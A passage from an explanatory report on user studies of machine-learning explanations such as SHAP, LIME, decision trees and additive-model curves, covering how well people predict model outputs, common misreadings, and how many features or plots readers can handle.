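| Predict the class, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Predict the class from memory | Wine | 72.3% | 63.9% |
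| Change the class | Wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time in the first two rows. The tree may have done better on mushrooms because those data are less linear, and a tree can show that one feature matters only when another has a certain value. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree.

Changing the class was harder than predicting it. The researchers' simulation of the participants suggests that people often repeated an earlier change, whether or not it suited the new case. It also suggests that larger changes worked better, because the explanation and the network switched class at different points. Someone who moved a feature just past the explanation's threshold could therefore fail to change the network's decision. Rerunning the network avoids this problem, and so do the curves of an additive network, because they show exactly what the network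 computes.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that that exactness doesn't guarantee understanding. The researchers gave 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line contained a small peak or valley that determined its class, and a highlight meant to mark it. The researchers varied how much of the highlight fell on the peak or valley. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 new lines, then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

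| Highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would again score 50%. The difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% fidelity was too uncertain to interpret, but accuracy was clearly lower at 70%. Even with perfect highlights, some people predicted very well while others did little better than chance, so a high fidelity score can't replace a test with readers. However, the lines had no familiar meaning, and people may do better with columns such as income and age.

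Neither experiment compares the curves of an additive model with SHAP scores, so the 2020 study remains the closest evidence on that question.

### Common misreadings

**Treating logits as probabilities.** Dervovic and colleagues gave 36 AI researchers and practitioners the coefficients of logistic models with only two features. Participants saw an input and its predicted probability, then were asked how the probability would change if one feature changed. Most got the direction right, but when asked for the size, they most often answered "don't know", and few answers were correct.

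Participants did much better with a version that replaces the sigmoid with a straight line, so that each point of the logit adds about 0.19 to the probability until it reaches 0 or 1. Their share of correct answers about size was an estimated 23 to 50 percentage points higher. The researchers didn't tell participants what kind of model they were using, which probably made the logistic version harder than it would be in practice. The straight line also rounds probabilities below about 7% to 0 and above about 93% to 1, so the example model's 0.047 would become 0 and its 0.993 would become 1.

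Readers can lose track of a contribution's sign because it depends on which class the plot explains. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts need from explanations under EU data protection law, used two SHAP plots for the same credit applicant. One showed the score for good credit falling from an average of 0.7 to 0.32, and the other showed the score for bad credit rising from 0.3 to 0.68. A feature that counted against the applicant was therefore blue (negative) in the first plot and red (positive) in the second.

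Readers can mistake a feature's contribution to a prediction for a cause of the real outcome. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Novices often used the plots to explain real events. One supposed that passengers with expensive tickets survived more often because they were in safer places with more lifeboats. That may be true, but the plot shows only how the model used the ticket price. Readers would be prone to the same mistake with an additive model's curve.

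Experts made the opposite error. They often ignored SHAP, and several blamed it for problems that came from the data or the model. On ten questions about the data and the model, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%, but the groups are too small for this difference to mean much.

**Mistaking a zero score for irrelevance.** If a feature's one-at-a-time score is 0, as x4's is in the example model, a reader may conclude that the feature never matters. The user studies described here didn't measure how often people make this mistake. "Changing this feature alone would make no difference" is a safer description than "this feature is unimportant".

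Readers may trust a curve too much where data are scarce, because the line looks equally solid whether it rests on ten thousand people or three. Shading the plot by the amount of data, as Agarwal and colleagues do, warns readers, but these studies didn't test whether readers heed the warning. Shading also wouldn't have helped with the spike at age 38, where the data were plentiful but wrong.

**Trusting a display because it looks clear.** In their survey, Kaur and colleagues gave about half the participants plots with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, especially if they used the additive plots. But few mentioned suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did.

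People can also find an explanation useful when it makes them worse at predicting a model's output. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) asked people to predict the output of programs that detect AI-written text. They rated LIME the most useful of three explanation methods, but their predictions were 13% worse after they saw its explanations. The other two methods, SHAP and a rule-based one, made no significant difference.

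### How many features or plots can a person use?

There is no established limit on how many weights people can use. In the apartment experiments, people did worse with eight coefficients than with two, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between three weights and six. The difference in tasks may explain this. Guessing a price requires estimating the whole sum, while guessing a class requires only its sign, which a few large contributions often determine.

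How well people can follow a model may depend more on the work needed to compute its output than on its number of features. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out models' outputs, including after small changes to the input. Participants were less accurate when this took more arithmetic and logical steps.

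For additive models, the shape of the curves matters too. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate how much mental effort the curves in 144 plots required. The number of peaks and dips in a curve explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. The ratings don't show whether people understood the plots, but they do suggest a reason to prefer smoother curves when a network with jumpier curves predicts no better, as in the intensive-care example of Agarwal and colleagues.

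A model with 20 features can have up to 190 pair terms, each with its own plot, on which a reader has to find two values and then judge a color. None of these experiments tested such plots, so a default limit of 20 pairs, as in GAMI-Net, isn't based on evidence about what people can read. For a single prediction, a bar chart of the largest contributions takes much less work to read, as long as it also shows the total for the features it leaves out. *Gamut*, a study of professional data scientists, found that they often weigh simplicity against completeness in this way and adapt explanations to their audience.

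Bank customers may need even simpler explanations. Kruschel and colleagues excluded 26 of their 83 recruits for failing a short test of reading line graphs. For people who would fail it, a sentence giving the result of directly testing a change, such as "with €5,000 less debt, the bank would have approved this loan", is probably more useful than any curve.
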